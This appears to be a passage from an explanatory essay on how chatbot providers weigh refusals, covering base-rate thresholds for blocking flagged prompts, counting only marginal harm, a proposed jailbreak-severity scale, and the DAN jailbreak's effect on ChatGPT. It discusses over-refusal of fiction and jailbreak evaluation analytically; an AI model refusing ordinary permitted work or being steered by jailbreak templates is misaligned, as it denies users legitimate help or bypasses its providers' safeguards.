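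If 1% of prompts are misuse, blocking everything the invented detector flags is worthwhile when letting one harmful prompt through would do more than 2.1 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. If 0.1% are misuse, the threshold is 21 times. The harm from helping with a nerve agent easily exceeds both thresholds. The harm from a villain's racist rant in a novel may not exceed even the lower one, and the harm from a burglary scene with a method from a hobbyist's handbook probably doesn't either.

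Only harm beyond what the user could have done anyway counts here. Anthropic has proposed that the industry rate jailbreaks in a similar way, by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how little effort an attack then needs and how easily people can find them. It designed the scale for cyberattacks, but the old templates fit it fairly well. In early 2023, DAN was easy to find, easy to use and worked on many subjects. But much of what it got ChatGPT to produce was swearing, invented facts or information already on the web, so it would have scored low on the first criterion.

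Providers can also limit the harm done when a chatbot misjudges a request. The chatbot can write a burglary scene but leave out the working steps for opening the door, which a novelist will hardly miss but a burglar would need.
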